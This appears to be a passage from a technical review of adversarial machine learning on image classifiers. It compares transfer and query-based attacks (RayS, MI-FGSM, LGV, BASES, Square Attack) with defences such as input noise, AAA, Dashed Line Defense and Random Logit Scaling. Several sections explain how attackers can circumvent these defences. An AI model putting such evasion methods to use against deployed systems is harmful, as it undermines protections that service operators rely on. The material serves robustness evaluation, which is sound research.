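The five-defence test is from 2020, and SENSE and Feature Scattering are no longer leading defences. New papers still use RayS, usually alongside other attacks. *SAFE* (2026), a defence for brain-computer interfaces, includes RayS and Square Attack as well as PGD and AutoAttack. It tests the black-box attacks at ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 but the white-box attacks at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, so the two groups can be compared directly only at 0.01 and 0.05.

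Newer decision-based attacks have barely improved on RayS against adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries per image on 200 images. On CIFAR-10, RayS succeeded on 20.5% of images, ADBA on 20.0%, and the better version of DPAttack on 22.5%, which is four more images than RayS. On ImageNet, the rates were 44.5% for RayS, 45.0% for ADBA and 50.5% for DPAttack. DPAttack's better starting direction evidently helps less against these networks than against undefended ones.

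*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a purifier that hides parts of an image, reconstructs them from the rest, and adjusts the image until the reconstruction error falls. They tested two reconstruction models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, each with and without fine-tuning on attacked images. The last column uses PGD with exact gradients, averaged over 20 random draws.

| Reconstruction model | No attack | RayS | AutoAttack | PGD, exact gradients |
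|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 88.57% | 77.29% | 40.65% | 40.53% |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 90.09% | 92.31% | 47.15% | 45.15% |
| Masked diffusion model | 92.03% | 93.39% | 64.97% | 50.57% |
| Masked diffusion model, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 93.03% | 75.83% | 62.13% |

In two rows, accuracy is higher under RayS than with no attack. The increase can only be noise, so RayS had essentially no effect, although PGD finds many adversarial examples. AutoAttack also overestimated the robust accuracy of the diffusion versions by about 14 points, so its success on the 2020 defences doesn't carry over to purifiers.

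The RayS column may not measure an attack on the purifier. Dou and colleagues define their black-box attacker as one who doesn't know about the defence, and they list FAB among the black-box attacks, although it needs gradients. Most likely, they attacked the bare classifier, where RayS reduced accuracy to 1.23%, and then passed the resulting images through the purifier. That would be a transfer test, and it wouldn't show how RayS performs when it queries the purifier itself.

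## Transfer attacks from naturally trained and robust surrogates

If RayS never queried the AMRM-Pure purifier, the high accuracy reported there came from a transfer test. Papers on defences often include transfer tests because they require no gradients from the defence and only one query per image. However, the result depends heavily on the surrogate.

A transfer attack computes the perturbation

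$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f'(x+z),\, y\big),$$

on the surrogate $f'$ and submits $x + \delta$ to the target $f$, which does not appear in the formula. PGD can solve the problem almost perfectly and still produce an image that the target classifies correctly, because it exploits details that only the surrogate has. Most methods for improving transfer try to stop the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

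### Momentum, transformations and ensembles

MI-FGSM, a 2018 attack on which many later ones build, adds momentum to PGD. It keeps a running total of past gradients and moves each pixel according to the sign of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = P\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

Dividing by the L1 norm gives every step's gradient the same total size. With μ = 1, the usual setting, all past gradients count equally, so a small bump in the surrogate's loss rarely reverses the attack's direction. Networks are more likely to share the broad slope of the loss than these small bumps. However, momentum can accumulate too much. Zheng and colleagues found that momentum attacks transferred less well when they ran for more iterations.

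Other methods change the image, the gradient or the surrogate. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested ten transfer attacks with the settings below. All except UAP also use momentum.

| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Adds up gradients over the steps |
| DI-FGSM | Randomly resizes and pads the image before half of the gradient computations |
| TI-FGSM | Blurs the gradient with a 15 by 15 filter, so that small shifts of the image matter less |
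| VMI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM | Correct each gradient using the gradients at five nearby images |
| Admix | Mixes a faint copy of another image into the input and averages over several such mixtures |
| SGM | Halves the gradient through a network's main blocks, relative to the shortcuts that bypass them |
| GHOST | Randomly rescales those shortcuts by up to 22% at each step |
| LGV | Trains the surrogate for five more epochs at a high learning rate and attacks the 40 versions saved on the way |
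| UAP | Finds one perturbation to add to every image |

An attacker with several surrogates can combine their scores or losses and look for a perturbation that fools all of them. Zheng and colleagues compared 30 transfer attacks on ImageNet at ε = 0.03, about 8/255. The best untargeted attack was SIA, which applies several transformations to a single image. They also tried 98 pairs of methods, and the best pair, SIA with an ensemble of five surrogates, had an average success rate of 78.5%. That average overstates how well the attack transfers, because the 17 target models include the five surrogates, on which the attack is white-box.

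### Less fully trained surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, used simple attacks but varied the surrogate. They saved each network after every training epoch and made adversarial examples on the intermediate versions. The standard choice of surrogate was the version with the lowest validation loss, which came between epochs 80 and 89. On CIFAR-10, versions from roughly epochs 20 to 40 worked much better as surrogates, even though they were worse classifiers.

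The table shows the accuracy of three naturally trained targets at ε = 0.05, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The PGD runs started from the original image.

| Target | PGD, fully trained surrogate | PGD, undertrained | MI-FGSM, fully trained | MI-FGSM, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.40% | 2.20% | 15.63% | 2.23% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.60% | 2.13% | 15.87% | 2.24% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.42% | 5.61% | 26.64% | 5.62% |

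Momentum helps on the fully trained surrogate but makes no difference on the undertrained one. This fits the idea that momentum carries the attack past local bumps in the loss, since the undertrained network seems to have fewer of them. Miller and Vosoughi measured the curvature of the loss near each image and found that momentum helped more at epochs where the curvature was higher, with an average correlation of 0.86.

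The best epoch was nearly the same for every target, so an attacker can choose it by testing on other models. On ImageNet the gains were smaller, and one of the five surrogates, a MobileNetV2, did not consistently benefit. Undertraining gave no advantage when both the surrogate and the target were robust networks.

These results also undermine the common practice of estimating worst-case transfer attacks by using a second copy of the target, trained with the same architecture and procedure, as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, an undertrained network with a different architecture could produce stronger attacks than a fully trained copy.

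Methods that retrain the surrogate remain among the strongest. LGV takes a trained network and trains it further at a high learning rate to try to reach a flatter region of the loss. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, LGV and similar methods performed best as a group, although the extra training takes a lot of compute.

### Gradient alignment

To a first approximation, transfer depends on whether the two models' gradients agree. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original image and $g_t$ that of the target's loss. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about $g_t \cdot \delta$. A white-box attacker would choose $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$, for an increase of $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_1$. An attacker who has only the surrogate uses $\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$ instead, and gets

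$$\varepsilon \sum_j g_{t,j}\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,j}) = \varepsilon\, \|g_t\|_1\, (2p - 1).$$

Here $p$ is the share of pixel values on which the two signs agree, weighted by the absolute value of each entry in $g_t$. If the target's gradient is (4, 1, −1) and the surrogate's is (2, −1, −3), the signs disagree only on the middle entry. That entry makes up one sixth of the target gradient's total absolute value, so $p = 5/6$, and the transferred step raises the loss by 4ε, compared with 6ε for a white-box step. If the signs agree no better than chance, the transferred step does not raise the loss.

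The formula also explains why undefended networks are easy targets. Their gradients are large, so even modest agreement can push an image over the decision boundary. With $p = 0.6$, the attack achieves a fifth of the white-box increase in loss, which may be enough. Adversarial training lowers $\|g_t\|_1$ because this norm determines, to first order, how much an attacker can raise the loss. At the same $p$, a transferred example still achieves a fifth of the white-box increase, but that increase is much smaller.

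Miller and Vosoughi tested this account by computing the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients at each epoch. For every pair of networks, higher similarity was associated with lower target accuracy. But similarity often stayed high late in training while transfer got worse, so alignment at the original image cannot fully explain transfer. An iterated attack soon moves away from that image, and on a sharply curved loss the first gradient poorly predicts later ones. A regression on similarity and curvature, with a constant for each surrogate, explained 68% of the variation in accuracy.

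Architecture is a less reliable guide to transfer. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of 12 networks from four families, two convolutional and two based on transformers. Examples transferred well within each family, but also between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer. A measure of how much two models' adversarial perturbations differ predicted transfer much better than architecture did. The measure is useful for choosing surrogates, although computing it is close to measuring transfer directly.

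### Shared non-robust features

Gradient alignment describes when attacks transfer but doesn't explain why separately trained networks should have similar gradients. One explanation, which Djilani and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Ilyas and others, is that the networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data.

Suppose thousands of pixel values are each 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs. The random variation in any one of them is far larger than 0.01, so no person would notice. But their sum identifies the animal reliably, and a network trained for accuracy will use it. An attacker with a budget of 4/255, about 0.016, can darken every one of these values in a picture of a cat until the pattern indicates a dog, and the picture will still look like a cat. Any other network that learned the pattern makes the same mistake, whatever its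 architecture.

Such a pattern is called a non-robust feature. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but a change within the budget can reverse it. Adversarial training makes these features useless because the training attack keeps reversing them, so the network has to rely on patterns that survive the attack, such as larger shapes. Examples made on a naturally trained surrogate should therefore mostly fail against a robust target. A robust surrogate should do better, since attacks on it have to change the features that robust models still use.

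Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better between models trained in the same way, and they offer the same explanation. The gradient measurements in *RobustBlack* are consistent with that explanation. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of naturally trained ones, even when the robust models differed greatly in architecture and size.

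### Two defences that withstood transferred examples

Two models that share weights do not necessarily have aligned gradients. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, the denoiser that won the 2017 defence competition had 75% accuracy on transferred examples but 0% under PGD on the whole system. Its developers had trained it to clean adversarial images so that the classifier's scores would match those for the originals, and they called their own transfer test a white-box evaluation.

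The surrogate in this test was the very classifier inside the defence. But if $t$ is the denoiser and $m$ the classifier, the gradient of the complete system is

$$\nabla_x L(m(t(x)), y) = J_t(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L(m(u), y)\big|_{u = t(x)},$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of the denoiser's derivatives. The transfer attack leaves out $J_t$ altogether and evaluates the classifier's gradient at an image that has not been cleaned. It therefore attacks a different function, and running it for longer would only produce better adversarial examples for that function.

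The runner-up in the competition resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so that an attacker could not know which version the network would see. It also used a form of adversarial training. Its developers tried to account for the randomness by attacking the average of the network's predictions over 21 fixed combinations of size and padding. Uesato and colleagues measured 36% accuracy on ImageNet under this attack at ε = 2/255.

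A perturbation that works on those 21 combinations may still fail on others. Uesato and colleagues attacked the expected margin over all the random choices by drawing a new combination at each gradient step. This reduced accuracy to about 1% on 1,000 images. The test with the surrogate had therefore overestimated robust accuracy by about 35 points, even though the surrogate imitated the defence reasonably well.

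### RobustBlack: natural surrogates against robust targets

The 2017 defences failed under white-box attack, so any transfer test they passed had overestimated their robustness. *RobustBlack* tests how well transfer attacks work against defences that hold up under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues took nine ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and used its 5,000 test images and its budget of ε = 4/255.

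They ran 14 black-box attacks. Ten were the transfer attacks in the table above, with a naturally trained WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. Two were hybrids, which use surrogates but also query the target:

- BASES runs PGD on a weighted ensemble of ten natural surrogates, submits the result, and adjusts the weights according to the target's response.
- TREMBA trains a network on four natural surrogates to generate perturbations, then searches that network's small input space with NES, using about 4,000 queries.

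The last two, Square Attack and the decision-based SignFlip, used only the target, with 1,000 queries per image.

Against an undefended ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded on 57.77% of images, BASES on 81.08%, TREMBA on 89.56% and LGV on 90.11%. Against a ResNet-50 with ordinary adversarial training, no transfer or hybrid attack exceeded 3.6%. The next table gives attack success rates on five of the nine robust models. The three ResNets use ordinary adversarial training from 2020. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-L are larger and also use extensive pretraining, data augmentation and weight averaging.

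| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA | SignFlip | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.28% | 2.27% | 2.36% | 4.06% | 4.60% | 20.58% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.68% | 2.92% | 2.83% | 3.56% | 4.29% | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.34% | 2.58% | 2.35% | 3.22% | 3.79% | 15.09% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.63% | 0.92% | 1.38% | 1.34% | 1.63% | 8.90% | 28.01% |
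| Swin-L | 0.56% | 1.03% | 1.26% | 1.25% | 1.65% | 8.65% | 25.98% |

(A success rate of 50.53% does not mean that the ResNet-18 has 49.47% robust accuracy. The leaderboard gives 25.32%, because the network already gets roughly half of the unaltered images wrong.)

AutoAttack broke about 40 times as many images on the ResNet-18 as MI-FGSM did, so the transfer attack from the natural surrogate missed nearly all of the adversarial examples that existed. MI-FGSM also gave a misleading ranking of the three ResNets. The ResNet-18 was clearly the weakest under AutoAttack, but MI-FGSM succeeded slightly more often against the ResNet-50. Square Attack, which uses the target's own scores, gave the same ranking as AutoAttack.

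More computation barely helped the attacks. Quadrupling the computation per image left BASES with a success rate of 2.56% and TREMBA with 5.24% on the robust ResNet-50. At ε = 16/255, four times the standard perturbation budget, MI-FGSM reached 10.52%, and running it for five times as many steps raised that only to 12.67%. TREMBA was the best surrogate-based attack at that budget, at 32.67%. Extra steps improve the example against the surrogate, but the surrogate's alignment with the target limits how much of that improvement transfers.

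Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable proxy for robustness to black-box attacks. That holds for the broad comparison between the 2020 models and the newer ones. The clearest exception is a defence that mixes the outputs of a robust network and a naturally trained one to gain accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack succeeded against it on 25.48% of images, the lowest rate of all nine models. But MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.03% and BASES on 4.77%, compared with 0.56% and 1.26% against Swin-L. Seven of the 14 attacks succeeded more often against this ensemble than against any of the three plain ResNets.

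The likely reason is the standard network inside the ensemble, which shares non-robust features with the natural surrogates. The rates are still low in absolute terms, and 2.03% is only about 100 images. But a developer who looked only at the leaderboard would misrank these models against an attacker who downloads an ordinary network and uses it as a surrogate.

### What changes with a robust surrogate

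The success rates above are low because the attackers used the wrong surrogates, which were naturally trained. In the last part of *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with a robust WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate and compared it with a naturally trained network of the same architecture. For the hybrid attacks, they replaced the natural ensembles with robust models, including a Swin-B. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with natural surrogates, then with robust ones.

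| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Ensemble with a standard network | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% → 15.96% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 2.00% → 7.59% | 0.51% → 8.94% |
| Admix | 64.75% → 15.22% | 1.88% → 14.40% | 2.52% → 7.00% | 0.93% → 8.21% |
| GHOST | 49.36% → 17.95% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 1.70% → 6.69% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.39% → 81.34% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 2.57% → 4.90% | 1.10% → 1.57% |
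| BASES | 81.08% → 17.94% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 4.77% → 11.77% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% → 67.54% | 4.06% → 10.58% | 2.94% → 5.33% | 1.25% → 4.40% |

Switching from naturally trained to robust surrogates raised GHOST's success rate on Swin-L by a factor of 15, and MI-FGSM's by more. Over all 11 attacks and four robust targets in this comparison, the average gain in the tables was about 6.5 points. Against the undefended network, success fell by about 35 points. The ensemble was also no longer especially vulnerable, as MI-FGSM, GHOST and BASES all did slightly worse against it than against Swin-L.

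LGV hardly benefited from the robust surrogate because its extra training at a high learning rate wipes out the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the versions that LGV saved from the robust network, and all had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas ten versions made by GHOST kept 51.54% on average. LGV's surrogate was in effect a naturally trained one, which also explains why it still fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images.

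The 12.55% for BASES, the highest transfer rate against Swin-L, may somewhat overstate what an attacker who knew less about the target could achieve. Its ensemble includes a robust Swin-B, a smaller version of the target's architecture that the same developers trained with the same recipe. A less informed attacker might not have such a similar surrogate. GHOST's 8.16% doesn't have this problem, because its surrogate is a convolutional network from a different team. Even the 12.55% is less than half of AutoAttack's rate.

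### Two studies from late 2025

Two later studies tested robust surrogates on many more pairs of models, and their results for undefended targets conflict. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks across 181 models. Most of the defended models came from RobustBench, and the perturbation budgets were the standard 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each data set, they chose as surrogates the least robust, median and most robust defended models under AutoAttack. The table shows the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points.

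| Data and targets | Natural surrogates | Least robust surrogate | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.43 | 14.72 | 20.85 | 22.23 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.21 | 5.36 | 8.16 | 7.75 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |

On both data sets, attacks transferred better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. The averages understate what a competent attacker could do, because they include some attacks that barely work on any model. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, VNI-FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.40 points with natural surrogates and by 17.19 points with the median defended surrogate. The means for defended surrogates against undefended targets, however, are too high because they include LGV, which removes its surrogate's robustness here as well.

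Fenaux and colleagues also report that a defended surrogate's robustness has little effect on transfer. They used ten CIFAR-10 models spanning the range of robustness and found correlations between robustness and transfer from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real effect.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) concluded that adversarial examples transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates than from standard ones, whether the target is adversarially trained or standard. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with the standard versions. The main test used four architectures as surrogates and eight as targets, each in both forms, on 2,000 ImageNet images. The attack, MIG, adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image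 to the real one. Adversarially trained targets had 13.16% accuracy on examples from adversarially trained surrogates and 48.09% on examples from standard surrogates. For standard targets, the figures were 26.58% and 32.88%.

In Awad and colleagues' experiments, a robust surrogate beat a standard one by about 6 points even on standard targets, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found it far worse on those targets. The results probably differ because the two studies count different models as robust. Awad and colleagues trained their models at ε = 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255. A network trained against such small changes may still use many non-robust features but have a smoother loss, which would make it a good surrogate for both standard and robust targets, much like an undertrained network. Neither study checked this by training the same network at several values of ε.

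The large attack budget of ε = 16/255 also makes the 13.16% figure less surprising. White-box PGD reduced all 36 adversarially trained models to between 3% and 13% accuracy at ε = 5/255, less than a third of that budget. At 16/255, they had hardly any robustness for a transfer attack to overcome.

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks all learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. In their example image of an ostrich, the robust network relies on the head, body and legs, while the standard network relies on feather texture and background. This would explain why attacks transfer between robust models, and it fits the results of all three studies. It does not show that robust models are better surrogates in general. For defences tested at the budget they were built for, the results of Fenaux and colleagues and *RobustBlack* are a better guide, and both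 support matching the surrogate to the target.

### Reading a transfer test

A defence that fails against natural surrogates is very weak, because each success is a real adversarial example that the attacker found with a downloaded network, without querying the defended model and probably with gradients poorly aligned to it. The JPEG defence had already failed in this way before SPSA lowered its accuracy from 15% to 0%.

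Resisting examples transferred from a natural surrogate is weak evidence of robustness. Such examples barely reduced the accuracy of the denoiser or the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Swin-L, although the three differed widely under white-box attack. The denoiser had 0% accuracy at ε = 2/255, while the ResNet-18 and Swin-L had 25.32% and 59.56% at ε = 4/255. This test is even weaker evidence of white-box robustness for a defence such as PubDef, which trains on examples from public surrogates like the ones in the test.

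Adding robust surrogates makes the test harder to pass. A tester estimating the risk from outsiders should include both naturally trained and robust surrogates, because an attacker can use both. This doesn't solve the problem with the denoiser, because a robust surrogate without the denoiser in front of it would still be a different function from the target.

### Keeping the defence secret

Since attackers do better with a matching surrogate, a developer might try to hide whether a model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game to calculate how much it would help. The table shows the average error rate of ImageNet models under VNI-FGSM, including the mistakes they make without an attack.

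| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A developer who announces a defence should expect an attacker to use a defended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. A developer who keeps the defence secret can do slightly better by deploying an undefended model at random 21.53% of the time. The attacker then gets the same expected error rate, 36.07%, with either a defended or an undefended surrogate, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. When the attacker can also choose among all nine attacks, secrecy lowers it by 0.18 points on ImageNet and does not lower it on CIFAR-10.

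Part of this small improvement comes from undefended models making fewer mistakes on ordinary images (24.22% compared with 28.34%), rather than from confusing the attacker. The game also gives the attacker only one attempt. An attacker who could query the service would soon notice an undefended model and break it with Square Attack or RayS.

These figures come from public image classifiers, and in the game the attacker can build or download surrogates trained on the same data as the target. Djilani and colleagues did not test large general-purpose models such as GPT and CLIP. Success rates on a commercial multimodal system could be higher or lower, since its training data is usually private and its developers may filter its inputs.

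## Defences that disturb or detect queries

An attacker without a good surrogate has to query the target model, often hundreds of times, and compare its outputs for nearly identical images. A developer can disrupt this process without retraining the model, either by making the outputs less informative or by detecting the near-identical queries. Most tests of these defences use naturally trained networks, so nearly all of the measured protection comes from the defences themselves.

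### Noise on inputs and features

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes adding fresh random noise to every image before classifying it, so a query $x$ returns the scores for $x + \nu v$, where $v$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\nu$ sets its size. The noise should be large enough to disrupt a comparison between two queries but too small to change most predictions. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, explain that query attacks rely on the output belonging to exactly the image submitted. They tested small noise against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the models kept almost all their accuracy.

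Take the pair of queries that SPSA makes along a direction $u$. If the scores are roughly linear over these distances, with gradient $g$, the attacker measures

$$f(x+\delta u+\nu v_1) - f(x-\delta u+\nu v_2) \approx 2\delta\, g\cdot u + \nu\, g\cdot(v_1 - v_2).$$

The first term is the signal, with a typical size of $2\delta\|g\|$, and the second is noise, with a typical size of $\sqrt2\,\nu\|g\|$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $\sqrt2\,\delta/\nu$, which does not depend on the size of the gradient. At ν = 0.02, about five of an image file's 256 levels, the ratio is 0.71 for δ = 0.01 and 0.07 for δ = 0.001.

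Repeating each query $k$ times and averaging the scores divides the noise by $\sqrt k$. To make the noise no larger than the signal, the attacker needs two repeats at δ = 0.01 and 200 at δ = 0.001. SPSA also averages over its random directions, and adding the noise to the earlier error formula gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \approx \frac{D}{n}\,\|g\|^2\left(1 + \frac{\nu^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

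The attacker therefore needs $1 + \nu^2/(2\delta^2)$ times as many directions for the same accuracy, or 3 times as many at δ = 0.01 and 201 times as many at δ = 0.001. Increasing δ is the remedy that needs the fewest queries, as long as the scores stay roughly linear over that distance.

Square Attack compares each new score with the best one so far. Noise can by chance make a useless square look like an improvement, and later squares then have to beat a falsely good score.

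Noise can also enter later in the network. Randomized Feature Defense adds it to the features just before the final layer, and Boundary Defense adds it to the output scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared these defences on 1,000 ImageNet images with a naturally trained ResNet-50, at ε = 0.05 and with up to 10,000 queries per image. The last three columns give attack success rates.

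| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.34% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.9 points | 97.02% | 85.89% | 64.46% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 points | 83.75% | 75.45% | 52.18% |
| Feature noise | 0.2 points | 79.63% | 77.52% | 57.97% |
| Output noise | 2.2 points | 78.42% | 87.78% | 76.45% |

In every row, at least one attack still succeeded on more than three quarters of the images. Successful NES attacks took an average of 1,406 queries without a defence and 2,998 with the stronger input noise.

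Dashtbani and colleagues also ran Square Attack with averaging on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Averaging ten copies of each query raised its success rate against the weaker input noise from 56.76% to 82.70%. But they kept the attack at 1,000 steps, so the averaged version could make ten times as many queries. In their main comparison, which allowed 10,000 queries without averaging, Square Attack reached 89.84% against the same defence. For feature noise, the rates were 71.59% with averaging and 70.94% without. The two tests used different samples of images, so small differences mean little, but averaging had no clear advantage over running the attack for longer.

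Noise sometimes changes the predicted label, which reduces accuracy but can also mislead decision-based attacks when they query close to the decision boundary. The effect on an L∞ attack such as RayS is probably small once it has found a good direction. In a linear model with normally distributed gradient entries, noise at ν = 0.02 blurs the boundary of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.0005 along the best direction, compared with a usual ε of 0.031.

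### AAA and the direction-reversing attack

Other defences keep the predicted label and change only the scores. The best-known earlier example is AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers"), from 2022. It alters the lead $L$, the score of the top class minus that of the runner-up. In its linear version, the service reports a lead of

$$2\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor\tau + \tau - L,$$

where τ is a fixed interval length. With τ = 6, a true lead of 5 becomes 1 and a true lead of 4 becomes 2. An attack that has just made progress sees the lead grow and rejects the change.

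An attacker who knows the rule can look for rising scores instead. AAA therefore also has a version in which the reported lead follows a sine wave, rising in some places and falling in others. Dashtbani and colleagues (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) both present attacks that reverse direction whenever they stop making progress. Against the sine version on CIFAR-10, reversing direction raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%, but it also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

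### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed their own defence to trap attackers moving in either direction. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length τ. Writing $t$ for the distance of $L$ above the bottom of its interval, the service reports one of two values:

$$\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor\tau + h\tau + (1-h)\,t \quad\text{or}\quad \lfloor L/\tau\rfloor\tau + h\tau - h\,t.$$

The first value rises with the true lead and the second falls. The choice alternates from one narrow strip of $t$ to the next, so a plot of the reported lead looks like dashed lines. In the main experiments, τ = 6, $h$ = 0.3 and each strip is 0.12 wide.

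With these settings, a true lead of 3.2 is reported as 4.04, 3.1 as 0.87, and 3.0 as 3.90. An attack that lowers the true lead from 3.2 to 3.1 therefore accepts the step as a large improvement. It then gets stuck, because every smaller true lead in the interval is reported as more than 0.87. It can escape only by leaving the interval in one step, which in the lowest interval means changing the label.

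Fu and colleagues prove that a standard attack on a randomised version succeeds with probability at most $p^{\lfloor(\tau-c)/c\rfloor}$, even with unlimited queries, where $p$ is the probability of reporting the first value and $c$ bounds how far the true lead can move in one step. With $p$ = 0.5, τ = 6 and $c$ = 0.5, the bound is about 1 in 2,000. The theorem assumes that the original image has a lead of at least τ and that every step is small. Square Attack's opening stripes can move the lead much further than a small step.

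The next table gives accuracy on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with a WideResNet-50, at ε = 0.05 and with 2,500 queries. All four attacks are versions of Square Attack. Random exploration accepts worse candidates with a fixed probability, and simulated annealing accepts them less often as it runs.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
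|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Direction-reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Random exploration | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues take the lowest accuracy in each column as the worst case, which makes Dashed Line the strongest defence, at 60.9%. But that figure comes from simulated annealing, which left 58.1% accuracy on a network with no defence. On MaxViT-T, a partly transformer-based network, the same attack left 81.4% with Dashed Line and 78.0% without it. The results show that Dashed Line stops the standard attack on most images and resists direction reversal. They are weak evidence of how it would fare against an effective adaptive attack, because simulated annealing hardly works even on undefended networks.

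### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all of the model's raw scores by a random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. They tried ranges from 0.5 to 10 and from 0.5 to 1,000. Because $m$ is positive, the order of the classes never changes, but the ratio between any two probabilities does:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

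If a two-class model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40%, the true lead is 20 points. The reported lead is 10 points at $m$ = 0.5 and 77 points at $m$ = 5. These swings are much larger than the change a typical attack step produces.

With the wider range, the success rates on the ImageNet ResNet-50 were 56.88% for NES, 48.52% for Square Attack and 21.41% for SignHunter, all lower than with any of the noise defences. Square Attack's successful runs took only 14 queries on average, so it generally succeeded almost immediately or not at all. In many of these runs, the opening stripes alone were presumably enough to make the model misclassify the image. A defence that preserves labels cannot prevent this, because the attacker can recognise a wrong label without seeing the scores.

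The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. Square Attack succeeded against the wider range on 43.05% of 1,000 images in the main comparison, but on 53.0% of all 10,000 test images in a separate experiment with the same network and query limit. Sampling error is too small to explain the ten-point difference, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

With ten copies of each query and 1,000 steps, averaging raised the attack's success rate against the wider range only from 36.34% to 42.53%. However, the attacker may not need to average. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled scores, and multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the DLR loss from AutoAttack. A query attack that used this loss would therefore get the same value for every $m$. The adaptive test with averaging doesn't cover this case, so it probably overstates the defence's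 strength.

The scaling also makes the reported confidence less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. That could matter to a hospital that uses the model's confidence to decide which cases to refer to a doctor.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, avoid randomness altogether, so averaging repeated queries achieves nothing. Their defence chooses the probabilities it returns so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them moves in a poor direction. If $f$ is the true lead in probability and $\tilde f$ is the lead computed from the returned probabilities $\tilde y$, the aim is to solve

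$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi,$$

where $y$ holds the true probabilities and ξ limits the distortion. The defence computes how each score depends on each pixel and uses this to work out a misleading gradient. It then searches numerically for probabilities that produce roughly that gradient, and restores the original top class if the search has changed it. This adds about 15% to the time needed to classify an image.

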